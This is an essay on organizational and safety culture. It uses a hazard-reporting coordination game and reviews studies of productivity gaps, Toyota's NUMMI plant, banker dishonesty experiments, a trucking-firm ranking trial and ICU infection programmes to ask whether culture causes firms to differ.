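### Two engineers and a hazard

An invented game shows how the same incentives can support two opposite patterns of behaviour. Two engineers at a chemical plant have each noticed a badly corroded pipe. Each must decide whether to report it without knowing what the other will do. If both report it, the managers believe them and replace the pipe, and each engineer gets a payoff of 4. If only one reports it, the managers ignore the warning, and that engineer is seen as an alarmist and gets 0. An engineer who stays silent gets 3 whatever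 the other does.

| An engineer's choice | Payoff if colleague reports | Payoff if colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | 3 | 3 |

Suppose one engineer thinks the other will report with probability p. Reporting then has an expected payoff of 4p + 0(1 − p), or 4p, and silence has a payoff of 3. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if p is at least 3/4.

Both joint reporting and joint silence are therefore stable, because an engineer who is sure what the other will do does best to do the same. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each reports with a probability of 3/4, but the slightest change in expectations upsets it.) Both engineers would prefer joint reporting, which gives each of them 4 instead of 3, but neither can bring it about alone. An engineer with no idea what the other will do might set p at 1/2. Reporting would then be worth only 2, compared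 with 3 for silence, so this engineer would stay silent. Reporting is the better choice only when p is above 3/4, so uncertainty can be enough to keep both engineers silent.

Cheng and Hsiaw's *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era* (2022) analyses a similar problem in more depth. In their model, people underreport misconduct because they don't know whether others will come forward and corroborate their account. One remedy they consider is a confidential holding tank for reports. In the engineers' game, a tank that released a report only when a second one arrived would raise the lone reporter's payoff from 0 to 3, so reporting could never leave an engineer worse off than silence. They also find conditions under which such policies do nothing or backfire.

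### Adding a bonus

Now suppose the plant pays a bonus for uninterrupted production. Let n be the bonus for silence minus any reward for reporting, so n is negative if the reward for reporting is larger. The payoff from silence is now 3 + n.

Joint reporting is stable only if 3 + n is at most 4, so n can be at most 1. Joint silence is stable only if 3 + n is at least 0, the payoff of a lone reporter, so n must be at least −3. Between these limits, an engineer reports only if p is at least (3 + n)/4.

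| Net bonus for silence, n | Payoff from silence | Confidence needed to report | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | −0.2 | none | joint reporting |
| −1 | 2 | 50% | both |
| 0 | 3 | 75% | both |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 95% | both |
| 1.2 | 4.2 | unattainable | joint silence |

When n is above 1 or below −3, incentives alone determine whether the engineers speak up. When n is between −3 and 1, whether they speak up depends on what they expect of each other.

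Joint reporting would hold over a narrower range of n for real engineers, because they sometimes miss hazards. Suppose each overlooks one hazard in ten. Even if both report everything they see, an engineer who notices the pipe can be only 90% confident that the other will report it too. Joint reporting then breaks down once n exceeds 0.6.

In *Organizational Design*, Kets (2021) finds a similar gap in a model of teamwork. Suppose two people share a project, and working on it costs each of them 1. The project is certain to succeed if both work, has a 50% chance if only one works, and has a 25% chance if neither does. The firm can pay each of them a bonus only if the project succeeds. A bonus of 2 is enough to make joint effort an equilibrium, but the firm must offer more than 4 to rule out an equilibrium in which neither works. Kets shows that the bonus a firm needs lies between these limits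 and is lower where the culture leads people to expect effort from one another. Two firms with the same technology can then perform differently because getting everyone to work would be too expensive for one of them.

The order of events matters too. Suppose the engineers have always reported hazards, and the plant then introduces a net bonus of 1.2 for silence. Silence is now worth 4.2, more than the 4 from joint reporting, so both stop reporting. A year later the managers abolish the bonus. This restores the original payoffs, but each engineer has seen the other keep quiet and now expects the other to stay silent. Reporting alone would bring 0 and silence brings 3, so neither engineer resumes reporting.

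To restore reporting through pay alone, the plant would have to offer a net reward of more than 3 for speaking up, pushing n below −3. Once the engineers had come to rely on each other's reports, the plant could withdraw the reward and they would keep reporting. Seat belt laws may have worked somewhat like this.

### Variation, effect and durability in the game

Two plants with exactly the same payoffs can have opposite habits, so the game passes the test of variation. It also passes the test of effect, because if someone persuaded each engineer at the silent plant that the other was about to report, both would report and the managers would replace the pipe, with no change in anyone's pay.

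The payoffs determine how large an incentive each culture can withstand. A culture of reporting survives a bonus for silence of up to 1, while a culture of silence survives a reward for reporting of up to 3. The silent culture is more durable because an engineer loses more by speaking up alone (3) than the two gain by speaking up together (1 each). Where whistleblowers suffer badly and successful reports bring little credit, we should expect bad habits to be harder to change than good ones.

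Pressure also works differently in this game than in the earlier model of North, South and East, where each extra unit reduced every plant's reports by five a month. Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.5 changes nothing at either plant. Raising it to 1.2 ends reporting at one plant and changes nothing at the other, where nobody was reporting. A researcher who studied the first increase might conclude that incentives hardly matter, while one who studied the second at the reporting plant might conclude that only incentives matter.

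The lag can also hide the effects of past incentives. If a company scraps a harmful bonus and reporting doesn't recover, the company may conclude that the bonus didn't cause the decline. An investigator who compares two plants with identical pay today will miss the bonus that one of them abolished five years ago.

### Where do the expectations come from?

The game shows that identical firms can differ, but not that any real firms differ for this reason. It also doesn't explain why one pair of engineers trust each other and another pair don't. *Cultural contingency and economic function* notes that game theorists have made little progress in understanding focal points in the four decades since Schelling.

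Kets goes further by drawing on psychology. In that model, people notice their own impulse to work or shirk, guess that others feel much the same, and then reason about how to respond. An organization's stories shape these impulses. If people hear often enough about colleagues who saved a project by working together, they may expect teamwork without thinking about it. New stories that contradict the old ones can leave people less sure how their colleagues will act, and the firm may then need larger bonuses. But Kets takes the strength of the culture as given and doesn't explain why some firms have better stories.

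Leaders can also influence expectations. In *Leadership, coordination, and corporate culture* (2013), a leader who sticks to a course makes it easier to commit to a plan but learns less from subordinates, which is a serious drawback if they know about problems the leader doesn't. Easley and O'Hara (2025) add in *Social and Economic Networks in Corporate Culture* that how employees treat each other at work and how they behave in their social lives influence each other. Two plants with the same organization chart might therefore have different cultures because the engineers at one of them play football together.

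The game also leaves out conscience. If one engineer would report a dangerous pipe whatever the other did, and the second engineer knew this, the second would report too, because 4 is better than 3. A larger workforce might need several such people to end the silence, depending on how many reports it takes to convince the managers.

The two plants have the same table of payoffs but differ in which column each engineer expects to be in, so an outsider could read every bonus plan and disciplinary rule without finding the difference. A sceptic may object that the game is still about incentives, since an engineer at the silent plant keeps quiet because speaking up would bring 0 instead of 3. Gorton and Zentefis treat social pressure as a kind of incentive too. The objection is fair if incentives are whatever people gain or lose by their choices. But by that definition, a manager who changes what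 engineers expect of each other without touching anyone's pay has changed the incentives, and a reformer who talks about culture could accept that.

A better reply for Hopkins would be that the lone reporter gets 0 because the managers ignore single warnings, and the company could require them to investigate every report. If this requirement raised the payoff for reporting alone above 3, silence would no longer be stable, and both engineers would report regardless of what they had expected each other to do.

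## Why do similar firms perform differently for years?

Like the two plants in the engineers' game, real firms in the same line of business often differ, at least in how much they produce. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviews studies of total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of inputs:

A = Y / (KᵃLᵇMᶜ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Within a narrow American manufacturing industry, such as saw blades, the plant at the 90th percentile typically makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio between such plants is more than five.

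These gaps often last for years. When economists predict a plant's productivity from its productivity a year earlier, they get a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, a plant with a 10% lead would keep about 7% after one year and less than 2% after five. Over longer periods, leads seem to fade more slowly than this calculation implies. Baily and colleagues (1992) ranked plants in 23 industries and found that 75% of those in the top fifth in 1972 were still in the top two fifths in 1977, compared with the roughly 40% expected from random reshuffling. The 75% figure gives more weight to plants with more employees. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *What Do Managers Do?*, note that it falls to 47% if every plant counts equally, so mainly the large plants stayed on top.

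Lasting performance gaps between similar firms are puzzling if incentives determine how firms behave. Plants in the same industry face similar markets, and the less productive ones are more likely to close, so they have a strong reason to copy the leaders. Competition narrows the gaps. Ready-mixed concrete can't be shipped far, so its makers compete locally. Where they have more local rivals, average productivity is higher and the weakest plants are missing, but large gaps remain even there.

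The plants may be less alike than they look. Syverson calls productivity a residual, and "in some ways a measure of our ignorance", because it includes the effect of every unmeasured input, such as better-trained workers. It can also include market power, since most data record revenue and a local monopolist can charge more for the same product. When researchers instead counted the physical output of simple goods such as cardboard boxes and white bread, they found slightly larger productivity gaps.

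Gibbons and Henderson also describe a study of 41 units in one company's food division. The units used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for similar customers. The best was three times as productive as the worst, and still twice as productive after the researchers allowed for unionization, the age of equipment, local labour markets and several other factors.

Even very similar firms may perform differently for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. When a company that installed car windshields started paying workers by the piece, productivity rose 44%. About half of the gain came from the incentive and half from a change in who came to work there. Someone who compared a crew on piece rates with one on the old pay, without knowing that their pay differed, could easily have attributed the gap to culture.

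Formal management practices explain some of the rest. Bloom and Van Reenen, whose work Syverson summarizes, scored more than 700 firms on 18 practices, including how they set targets and promote people. Scoring at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity, or 10% to 23% of the gap between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. Much of the gap remains unexplained, and culture is only one possible explanation.

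### Promises that are hard to copy

A firm may fail to copy a better rival because it doesn't know it is behind, doesn't know what the rival does differently, or has too little to gain. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, focus on firms for which none of these explanations holds. People have written more than 300 books about Toyota, yet other carmakers struggled for years to imitate it, despite spending heavily. Gibbons and Henderson suggest that practices this hard to copy often rest on relational contracts, which are unenforceable understandings also discussed in the literature following Kreps.

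On Toyota's assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord to call a supervisor, and if they can't fix it in time, the line stops. For a popular model, a stoppage can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit (Helper and Henderson, 2014, *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*). No contract could list every fault that justifies stopping the line, so workers have to trust supervisors not to punish an honest mistake, and supervisors have to trust workers not to pull the cord to get a rest.

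Gibbons and Henderson call this the problem of credibility, and they analyse it as a repeated game. Let C be what a supervisor gains each month by keeping the promise, D the gain in the month of breaking it, and P the monthly gain afterwards, when workers no longer cooperate. If r is the monthly rate at which the supervisor discounts the future, keeping the promise pays when:

C + C/r > D + P/r, or r < (C − P)/(D − C)

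Suppose a supervisor has promised not to punish workers who stop the line. Keeping the promise earns the supervisor 1 in every period, while breaking it earns 2 once and 0 in every later period. At a discount rate of 0.25 per period, keeping the promise is worth 1 + 1/0.25, or 5, and breaking it is worth 2. But if a rush order raises the one-time gain from breaking the promise to 6, the supervisor does better to punish the next worker who stops the line. A supervisor who expects to leave soon has a higher discount rate and will break the promise for a smaller gain.

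Such understandings are part of an organization's culture because members share them and teach them to newcomers. But in this model, people keep their promises only because they would lose more later by breaking them than they would gain now. Gibbons and Henderson deliberately leave out other kinds of trust. A culture of this sort can therefore pass the test of durability under moderate pressure but fail it when the temptation is large enough.

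The other problem is clarity, or whether people understand what has been promised. After the Swiss bank Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, the whole industry had two bad years, and First Boston's bankers accepted low bonuses in line with those elsewhere. In the third year the firm did better than before but worse than its competitors, and Credit Suisse set bonuses accordingly. The bankers were outraged, and many prominent ones left. They had thought the rule was to match what other leading banks paid, while the Swiss had thought it was to pay for performance. Both rules had led to low bonuses in the first two years, so nobody had noticed the disagreement.

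Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, faced a similar ambiguity. Its workers in Cleveland received discretionary bonuses that were often about as large as their piece-rate pay. Then the company expanded abroad and lost so much money that it made an overall loss, even though Cleveland had record earnings. Until then, nobody had needed to ask whether the bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln decided that Cleveland's counted, and borrowed money to pay the bonuses.

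Problems with credibility and clarity can make each other worse. If a supervisor promises not to punish workers for stopping the line, then reprimands someone for stopping it over a loose trim panel, the other workers can't be sure whether the supervisor has broken the promise or is explaining what it covers. A new manager might make a credible promise on the first day, perhaps by putting money behind it, but people learn what it covers only as cases come up.

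Luck plays a part too. Gibbons and Henderson describe a model by Sylvain Chassang in which a manager doesn't know at first which of a worker's actions are useful. To discourage idling, the manager has to withhold cooperation after failures, even honest ones. Trying new things therefore risks losing cooperation, and at some point the pair stop and stick with what they know works. Pairs that started out identical can stop at different points and perform differently from then on. *Inside Organizations* (Gibbons, 2009) calls this kind of lasting effect of early events path dependence.

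Gibbons and Henderson present their argument as a hypothesis that still needs careful testing. They concede that they chose Toyota and Lincoln because the companies' relational contracts had succeeded.

### The same workers under Toyota

The reopening of the General Motors plant at Fremont, California, comes close to a natural experiment. The plant had been one of GM's least productive. Unexcused absenteeism often exceeded 20%, more than 1,000 grievances were outstanding, and a senior union member described relations with management as an "ongoing war". GM closed the plant in 1982. Two years later it reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, which agreed to rehire the entire union hierarchy. Former Fremont employees made up 99% of the assembly workers and 75% of the skilled trades. According to Helper and Henderson, NUMMI later matched the productivity and quality of Toyota's plants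 in Japan.

This makes it hard to argue that the workers or their union had been the problem, or that Toyota's methods worked only in Japan. The old habits also changed quickly once the plant changed hands, as Hopkins would expect. They had made some sense under the old regime. Joel Smith, a NUMMI worker, remembered people protecting their jobs by working slowly, refusing to show colleagues how to do the work, and occasionally sabotaging equipment.

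But Toyota's system changed the structure of the work as well as the culture. A GM assembly worker in the 1960s and 1970s might tighten the same few bolts every 60 seconds, while engineers designed the work and a separate department checked the cars. Toyota specified each movement even more closely, down to which hand should pick up a bolt, but it trained workers to do six to eight jobs, taught them statistics, made them responsible for quality and let them stop the line. Incentives had probably changed too, because the workers had seen the plant close once. The 99% figure is the share of NUMMI's assembly workers who came from Fremont, not the share of Fremont workers who came back, so the most hostile of the old workforce may have stayed away.

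GM's attempts to copy NUMMI are more informative about culture. A vice president ordered one manager to photograph every square inch of the plant and make a GM factory look the same. The manager knew this wouldn't work, because photographs couldn't capture motivation or good relations with the union. GM's plant at Van Nuys, also in California, adopted some of the practices but improved much less than NUMMI and soon closed. GM took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's methods consistently.

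Much of the difficulty was credibility. In 1984 GM proposed changing its union contract to allow teams and joint problem solving, but a leaked memo suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. Toyota had no such history with the Fremont workers. Even if GM's intentions had changed, its workers could well have kept believing that it would use any concession against them, much as the engineers in the game kept quiet after the managers abolished the bonus.

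However, GM hadn't changed its incentives much either. Its local managers still answered for short-term financial results, and one who threw out a visitor promoting the NUMMI system apparently kept his job. GM asked suppliers to move close to its Buick complex but promised them no future business. Under those conditions, people had present as well as past reasons to distrust GM. Van Nuys had also adopted only some of a set of practices that may work only in combination. NUMMI shows that a new structure can change a workforce's habits, but we can't tell from GM's other plants whether the old habits would have resisted a full set of reforms.

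### Measuring culture's share

Researchers have also measured culture directly and compared it with performance across many firms. The results depend heavily on whom they ask. *Embedded Culture as a Source of Comparative Advantage* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2024) summarizes an earlier study by the same researchers of the companies in the S&P 500 index. It found that 85% had a section of their website about corporate culture, but the values advertised there did not correlate with short-term or long-term performance. Enron displayed integrity as a value in its lobby before it collapsed in a fraud. But firms whose employees trusted management had higher market valuations. This fits the idea that culture matters when people believe in it, though a firm's success may also give employees good reason to trust management.

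Graham, Harvey and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,900 chief executives and finance chiefs for *Corporate Culture: Evidence from the Field* (2017). Of these, 92% thought improving their culture would raise their firm's value, and only 16% thought it was already where it should be. Everyday norms were at least as closely related to good results as stated values were. But the data were mostly executives' opinions about both the culture and the results, so the halo effect may have biased them. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically. For executives who gave their names, they also checked company accounts and found that stronger norms went with higher profitability. That reduces the concern about the halo effect but doesn't rule out Van den Steen's point that success can itself produce a strong culture.

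Graham and colleagues also argue that if two similar firms have exactly the same technology, contracts and other formal inputs but different output, culture probably explains the difference. But a single overlooked pay scheme, like the one for the windshield installers, could also explain it.

Gorton and colleagues recommend splitting culture into parts, such as values, norms and knowledge, and studying each separately. This seems sensible, since a slogan on a website and employees' trust in their managers evidently relate differently to performance.

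Banks offer evidence about risk rather than output. *This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, compares how bank shares performed in the 1998 financial crisis, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and in the crisis that began in 2007. Banks that did badly in the first tended to do badly in the second, and the researchers could not attribute this to banks keeping the same chief executive. So these banks did not, on the whole, become safer after their losses, and something about them outlasted their leaders. It could have been a shared appetite for risk. But banks that did badly twice also tended to have more debt, rely more on short-term funding and grow faster. A business model can persist for other reasons, including bonuses that reward growth, and the share prices don't show which explanation is right.

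Guiso and colleagues think economists have paid too much attention to culture that managers design for a purpose. They are more interested in "embedded culture", the beliefs and values that employees bring from the society around them. The pasta maker Barilla had technologically identical plants in northern and southern Italy, but the southern plant was less productive, mainly because absenteeism was higher. Guiso and colleagues attribute the absences to workers who distrusted management, trusted one another and covered for absent colleagues. Barilla later managed to change the southern plant's culture.

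A study of an Italian bank provides stronger evidence of causation because it tracked employees who moved between branches. Absenteeism and misconduct varied widely among the branches, and employees who moved tended to adopt the habits of their new branch, especially if people there worked less hard. This is good evidence that colleagues influence conduct within one company. Part of that influence may still come from incentives, since a manager is less likely to catch any one shirker when many people shirk.

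If employees bring a culture from outside, the firm's own structure can't have created it, so this embedded culture is a strong candidate for an independent cause. But it explains the differences between Barilla's northern and southern plants better than those between two saw blade factories in the same town, because neighbouring firms hire from the same society.

### Why productivity is a poor guide to safety

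Most of this research is about output or profit, and a productive plant may still be dangerous. A refinery that postpones maintenance uses fewer hours and spare parts to make the same amount of fuel, so its measured productivity rises until something breaks. Caskey and Ozel's findings on injuries and output per employee are consistent with this. Helper and Henderson note that the pace of work was sometimes punishing even at Toyota. Productivity and safety can also support each other, since workers who feel free to stop the line over a bad weld may also stop it over a gas leak. But we can't use one to measure the other, and Helper and Henderson's account of NUMMI's success is about productivity and quality, not accidents.

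Gaps in safety may last longer than gaps in productivity. A firm with high costs can see the problem in its accounts every year, and competition may eventually put it out of business. But a plant with poor process safety can run profitably for decades without an explosion, and its managers may take that record as proof that they have nothing to learn from others.

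## What do experiments show when pay is held fixed?

Researchers comparing existing firms may overlook a difference in pay, as could easily have happened with the windshield installers. Experimenters can set pay themselves, or at least work inside one company where pay stays the same, and then see whether people still behave differently.

### A merger between two vocabularies

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, grew very small cultures in the laboratory. Two students formed a "firm", and each had the same 16 pictures of office scenes. In every round the experimenter pointed out eight pictures to one student, the manager, who had to describe them so that the other, the employee, could pick out the same eight in the same order. Faster pairs earned more. If a round took t seconds, rounded up to the nearest ten, each student earned, in dollars:

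Pay = 1 − t/300

Pairs began with long descriptions and soon shortened them. One pair first described a picture as two men and a woman looking at charts on a pair of computers, and ended up saying "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

Then the experimenters merged two firms. A manager from one of them gave instructions to their old partner and to an employee from the other firm at the same time. The employees' pay formula stayed the same, and the manager earned the average of what the two employees earned. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. A round of that length pays about 57 cents, while a 48-second round pays 83 cents. All 11 merged firms were slower in their first five rounds than the original pairs had been in their last five. The old partners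 slowed down too, because they had to wait while the manager explained things to the newcomer. Three people might be slower than two, so Weber and Camerer also ran five sessions with groups of three from the start. Those groups were as fast as the pairs.

So the firms had the same task and the same pay but developed different shorthand, much as Crémer's theory allows, and the difference affected how well they worked together after merging. This passes the tests of variation and effect on a small scale. But neither firm's shorthand was better before the merger. The damage came from the mismatch, so the experiment doesn't show whether one culture can be safer than another. The damage also faded quickly: by the fourth round newcomers were about as fast as old partners, and in the last five rounds the merged firms took 61 seconds on average, compared with 52 before the merger. The participants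 also had no values to defend or careers to protect, and a real merger, such as Boeing's with McDonnell Douglas, changes who holds power.

The students underestimated how long the merged firms would take. They predicted an average of 69 seconds, but the merged firms took 86, even though the students had seen the full record of both firms' times before the merger and could win money for an accurate forecast. Afterwards, employees from the acquired firm rated their new manager's competence at 4.8 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for their old one. Employees who stayed with their old manager recognized that the newcomer had the harder job but still rated the newcomer as less competent than the manager. The students blamed each other for a problem that came from their different vocabularies, whereas accident inquiries may be too quick to blame culture.

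### Bankers and coin tosses

A vocabulary is a minimal form of culture, and most people who worry about culture are thinking of values. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested honesty among 128 employees of a large international bank. (This is Alain Cohn, not the Cohn who studied buyouts.) Each banker tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and the bankers knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win. They were paid only if their winnings at least matched those of a randomly drawn participant in a pilot study, a rule meant to imitate the competitiveness of banking.

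Nobody could tell whether any one banker had lied, but honest reports from a large group should contain about 50% wins. Before the tosses, the researchers randomly chose some of the bankers to answer seven questions about their jobs and asked the rest about things like how much television they watched. The television group reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with complete honesty. The group asked about their jobs reported 58.2%. If people lie only in their own favour, this group reported about 8 of every 50 losing tosses, or 16%, as wins.

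Dishonest people may be more likely to go into banking, but random assignment spread them across both groups, and both groups faced the same payoffs. Questions about their jobs had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students.

The job questions might have reminded the bankers of their bonuses rather than of any shared values. Cohn and his co-authors reply that traders and asset managers, who face more competitive pay, should then have reacted more strongly than support staff, but they didn't. The questions also didn't make bankers expect more cheating from other bankers, so the engineers' game, which depends entirely on expectations about colleagues, describes the result poorly. The questions did make the bankers more inclined to agree that financial success determines social status, and those who agreed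 more strongly also reported more wins. Some may have acquired that belief from the bank, while others may have already held it when they joined.

Zoe Rahwan and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 and 2016 with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the job questions made no significant difference to the bankers' reports. The sample was six times as large as the original, so an effect of the original size would probably have shown up.

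The title of that announcement is a little too favorable to bankers. The supplement to Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, shows that the Asia-Pacific bankers reported more wins than a fair coin would produce, whether or not they had just been thinking about work. They apparently cheated a little either way, and thinking about work didn't noticeably increase the cheating.

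The procedure also differed from the original study's. The maximum prize was $140 rather than $200, and the researchers told participants that the study was about norms and attitudes among professionals, which may have made them more guarded. About 30% of the Asia-Pacific bankers said they knew of this kind of research, though the reminder had no significant effect on the others either. In the Middle East, the job questions may not have worked at all. Bankers in the original study who had answered them were more likely to complete word fragments with banking terms, but the Middle Eastern bankers weren't. That may have been a problem with the test, since many of them turned the fragment for "broker" into "cooker", a local word for a stove.

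Most of the argument since then has been about which banks took part. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two agreed, both commercial banks. Rahwan and Fasolo (2019), in *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive*, suggest that the results may differ because banking culture varies from country to country, or because publicity around the first study left them with banks that were confident of their own honesty. Ritter (2019), in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, reports that the original team agreed that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to volunteer, and pointed out that the bank they had studied had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes. They also said they had never meant to imply that all banks have a bad culture, and they doubted that the new study could show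 whether their result applied elsewhere.

The original team had some evidence that its result held at other banks, where 80 employees gave about the same results as the first group, according to CBS News' *Banking industry culture fosters cheating*. But the team's paper drew conclusions about "the banking industry", and the later results from 768 bankers make that claim hard to sustain.

Both sides can accept that some banks have a culture that encourages lying and others don't. Such variation would help answer this question, but these banks are poorly matched. The first did trading and investment banking, while the later two were commercial banks in other countries, probably with different pay. Also, if researchers explain every failed replication by a difference in culture, no result could count against the theory. A better test would be to measure the culture of many banks first, predict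 where the job questions would increase lying, and then run the coin-toss experiment, though banks with bad cultures would have to agree to take part.

### Rankings at a trucking firm

A field experiment at a large American transport company avoids many of these problems because all the sites belonged to one firm and did similar work. In *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2020) studied what happened when the company installed recorders in its trucks to measure how efficiently people drove. Managers wondered whether to post the drivers' scores where everyone could see them.

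The company had also begun a ten-year programme modelled on Toyota's production system. The first phase dealt only with values and didn't change anyone's pay, formal incentives or work processes. Supervisors encouraged drivers to raise problems freely and solve them as a group, in place of the individualism American truckers are known for. The drivers had no explicit bonus scheme, and promotion usually went by seniority. When the experiment started, only some sites had begun this phase.

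The researchers randomly assigned 143 sites with about 5,000 drivers to one of three conditions. Some sites posted scores with names, some posted them with employee numbers, and the rest posted nothing. Taking all the sites together, the postings had no effect. But this average concealed two opposite reactions. A 2016 draft of the paper reports that named postings reduced wasted fuel by 1.7% at the sites with the old individualist values and increased it by 3.8% at the sites that had begun the teamwork programme, in each case compared with similar sites that posted nothing. The estimate of interest is the difference between the two effects:

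3.8 − (−1.7) = 5.5%

Economists call this a triple difference. It measures the change in a site's fuel use after the postings, compares that change between sites with and without postings, and then compares the resulting gap between the two kinds of culture. Anything that affected every site at once, such as the weather or the new recorders, cancels out.

Culture is a moderator here, since the same list of names improved driving under one set of values and worsened it under the other. Other results fit this reading. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture*, which summarizes the published study, postings that showed employee numbers instead of names had no effect, so drivers seem to have cared about who was above and below them. At the teamwork sites, the best drivers reduced their effort most clearly, which the researchers interpret as consideration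 for colleagues whom the list embarrassed. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis using a survey score for how collectively minded each site was in place of the programme, but not when they used a score for satisfaction with pay and benefits. The company's managers stopped the postings as soon as they saw the results.

The researchers randomized the postings but not the values, which is the study's weakest point. The company chose where to start its programme, mainly to reduce travel for the managers who ran it. The teamwork sites were larger and their trucks got fewer miles per gallon, and drivers at large sites might dislike public rankings for reasons unrelated to teamwork. The result held up when Blader and colleagues compared only similar sites, but those sites could still differ in unmeasured ways. The researchers also had to drop 72 sites from the first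 half of the study because hardly any had followed the instructions, and their main estimates cover only the 30 days before and after the postings began.

Hopkins could reasonably cite this study for his view too, since conduct changed after senior managers decided on the new values, paid for the programme and sent people to run it. The study shows that two sites with identical pay can respond differently to the same policy because of what their people have come to value, but not that such values arise or last without senior managers' support. A safety manager who posts a public table of who reports the most leaks might increase reporting at one plant and reduce it at another, and a pilot at the first wouldn't reveal the problem at the second.

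### A checklist and a culture programme

None of these experiments measured harm to anyone. The Michigan intensive care project, which combined a checklist with a culture programme, did count bloodstream infections, and their median rate fell to zero. (A median of zero means that at least half the units had no infections in a given quarter, not that infections disappeared.)

In the culture programme, staff learned about the science of safety, identified hazards on their own unit and studied what had gone wrong in particular cases. A senior executive worked with each unit to find resources. Peter Pronovost, who helped lead the project, later recalled that nobody disputed the items on the checklist, "but everyone objected to the change in culture".

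Martinez and colleagues propose comparing changes in a unit's culture score with changes in its infection rate. This would work in Michigan because every unit reported its infections monthly and staff completed the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire at the beginning and the end. The next step would be to add data on how often staff followed the checklist and see whether adherence or culture was more closely associated with the fall in infections. They also suggest checking whether the programme worked better on units that started with a good culture, which would make culture a moderator, as in the trucking firm.

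Suppose two units both raise their use of the checklist from 50% to 90% of procedures, but only one improves its culture score. If infections then fall equally at both, culture has apparently added nothing beyond the checklist. But the improved culture may still have increased checklist use at that unit, if nurses there had begun to stop doctors who skipped a step. The paper describes this analysis but does not carry it out. A randomized trial would give a clearer answer if it assigned some units the checklist alone, some the culture programme alone, some both and some neither.

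A more basic problem is that Michigan's headline figures compare the same units before and after the project, so they can't show what would have happened without it. Infection rates fell by 41% after a later national programme in more than 1,800 American hospital units, but that figure alone has the same limitation.

That doubt proved serious when England tried to repeat the project in a programme called Matching Michigan. Intensive care units joined in four groups at different times, which let the evaluators compare trained units with units still waiting for training. Bion and colleagues (2013) reported that the infection rate in adult units fell 60% over 20 months, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But the fall didn't speed up after a group received its training. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, which the programme could hardly have prevented,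 were falling in parallel. The evaluators concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections across England.

A before-and-after comparison alone would have made England look like a second success for the checklist and the culture programme. Michigan is therefore weak evidence for the effect of culture, although this doesn't prove that its improvement was also part of a trend. English hospitals had already been under pressure to reduce infections, so many units may have adopted the useful practices before the training arrived, leaving them less to gain than Michigan's units.

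### Trying to change the climate of a whole company

A few researchers have randomized attempts to change culture itself, which neither the trucking firm nor the Michigan project did. Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter (2021), in *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations*, randomly assigned large Turkish corporations to a programme meant to improve how colleagues treated each other. Staff at corporations that received it became less inclined to undermine one another and more willing to return favours. They described their workplace as more collegial, and fewer of them left. The researchers think the likely reason was better relations between leaders and subordinates.

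This is the best evidence here that a deliberate effort can change a climate and that the change has consequences, because the corporations that took part were chosen at random. Some of the outcomes are self-reports about the workplace, and people who have just taken a course on good relations may give the answers they think are expected, though turnover is less open to this bias. But the participants were office professionals, and the experiment doesn't show whether fewer resignations go with fewer accidents.

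*Establishing Corporate Culture Through Communication* (Karasik, Rouen and Whillans, 2025) reports a newer trial with a weaker design, involving 461 employees at two construction-supply companies owned by the same private equity firm. The employees owned shares, and some of them received shareholder letters about the new culture their company wanted. The letters described concrete norms of behaviour at four locations and abstract values at eight. The trial measured staff turnover and how far employees believed statements about the culture.

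The comparison between norms and values is useful because Hopkins and others suspect that abstract values achieve little. However, all 12 locations that received letters belonged to one company, and the five that received none belonged to the other, so any difference between the two groups could just be a difference between the companies. The researchers registered the trial in June 2025, about six months after it ended, and the registry entry gives no results.

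### Why a disaster trial would take a century

In these experiments, people on the same pay sometimes behave differently because of the values they share with their colleagues. The Turkish and trucking studies suggest that managers can change those values without changing pay, but the results with bankers are a reason not to generalize from one organization. Almost no one has tested whether such values last. No experiment established a good culture in a group and then paid its members to abandon it, and most of the studies lasted between an hour and a few months.

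They also concern events that happen all the time. Drivers waste fuel every day, and a hundred intensive care units will see enough infections in a year to compare. Explosions are too rare for this. Suppose a major accident happens once in every 1,000 years of operating a plant, and a culture programme would cut that rate in half. Let a be the yearly accident rate without the programme and b the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of plant-years needed in each group is roughly:

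N = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

With a at 0.001 and b at 0.0005, N is about 47,000. A trial with 1,000 plants, half of them in the programme, would have to run for 94 years. Over that time, we would expect about 47 major accidents in one group and 24 in the other.

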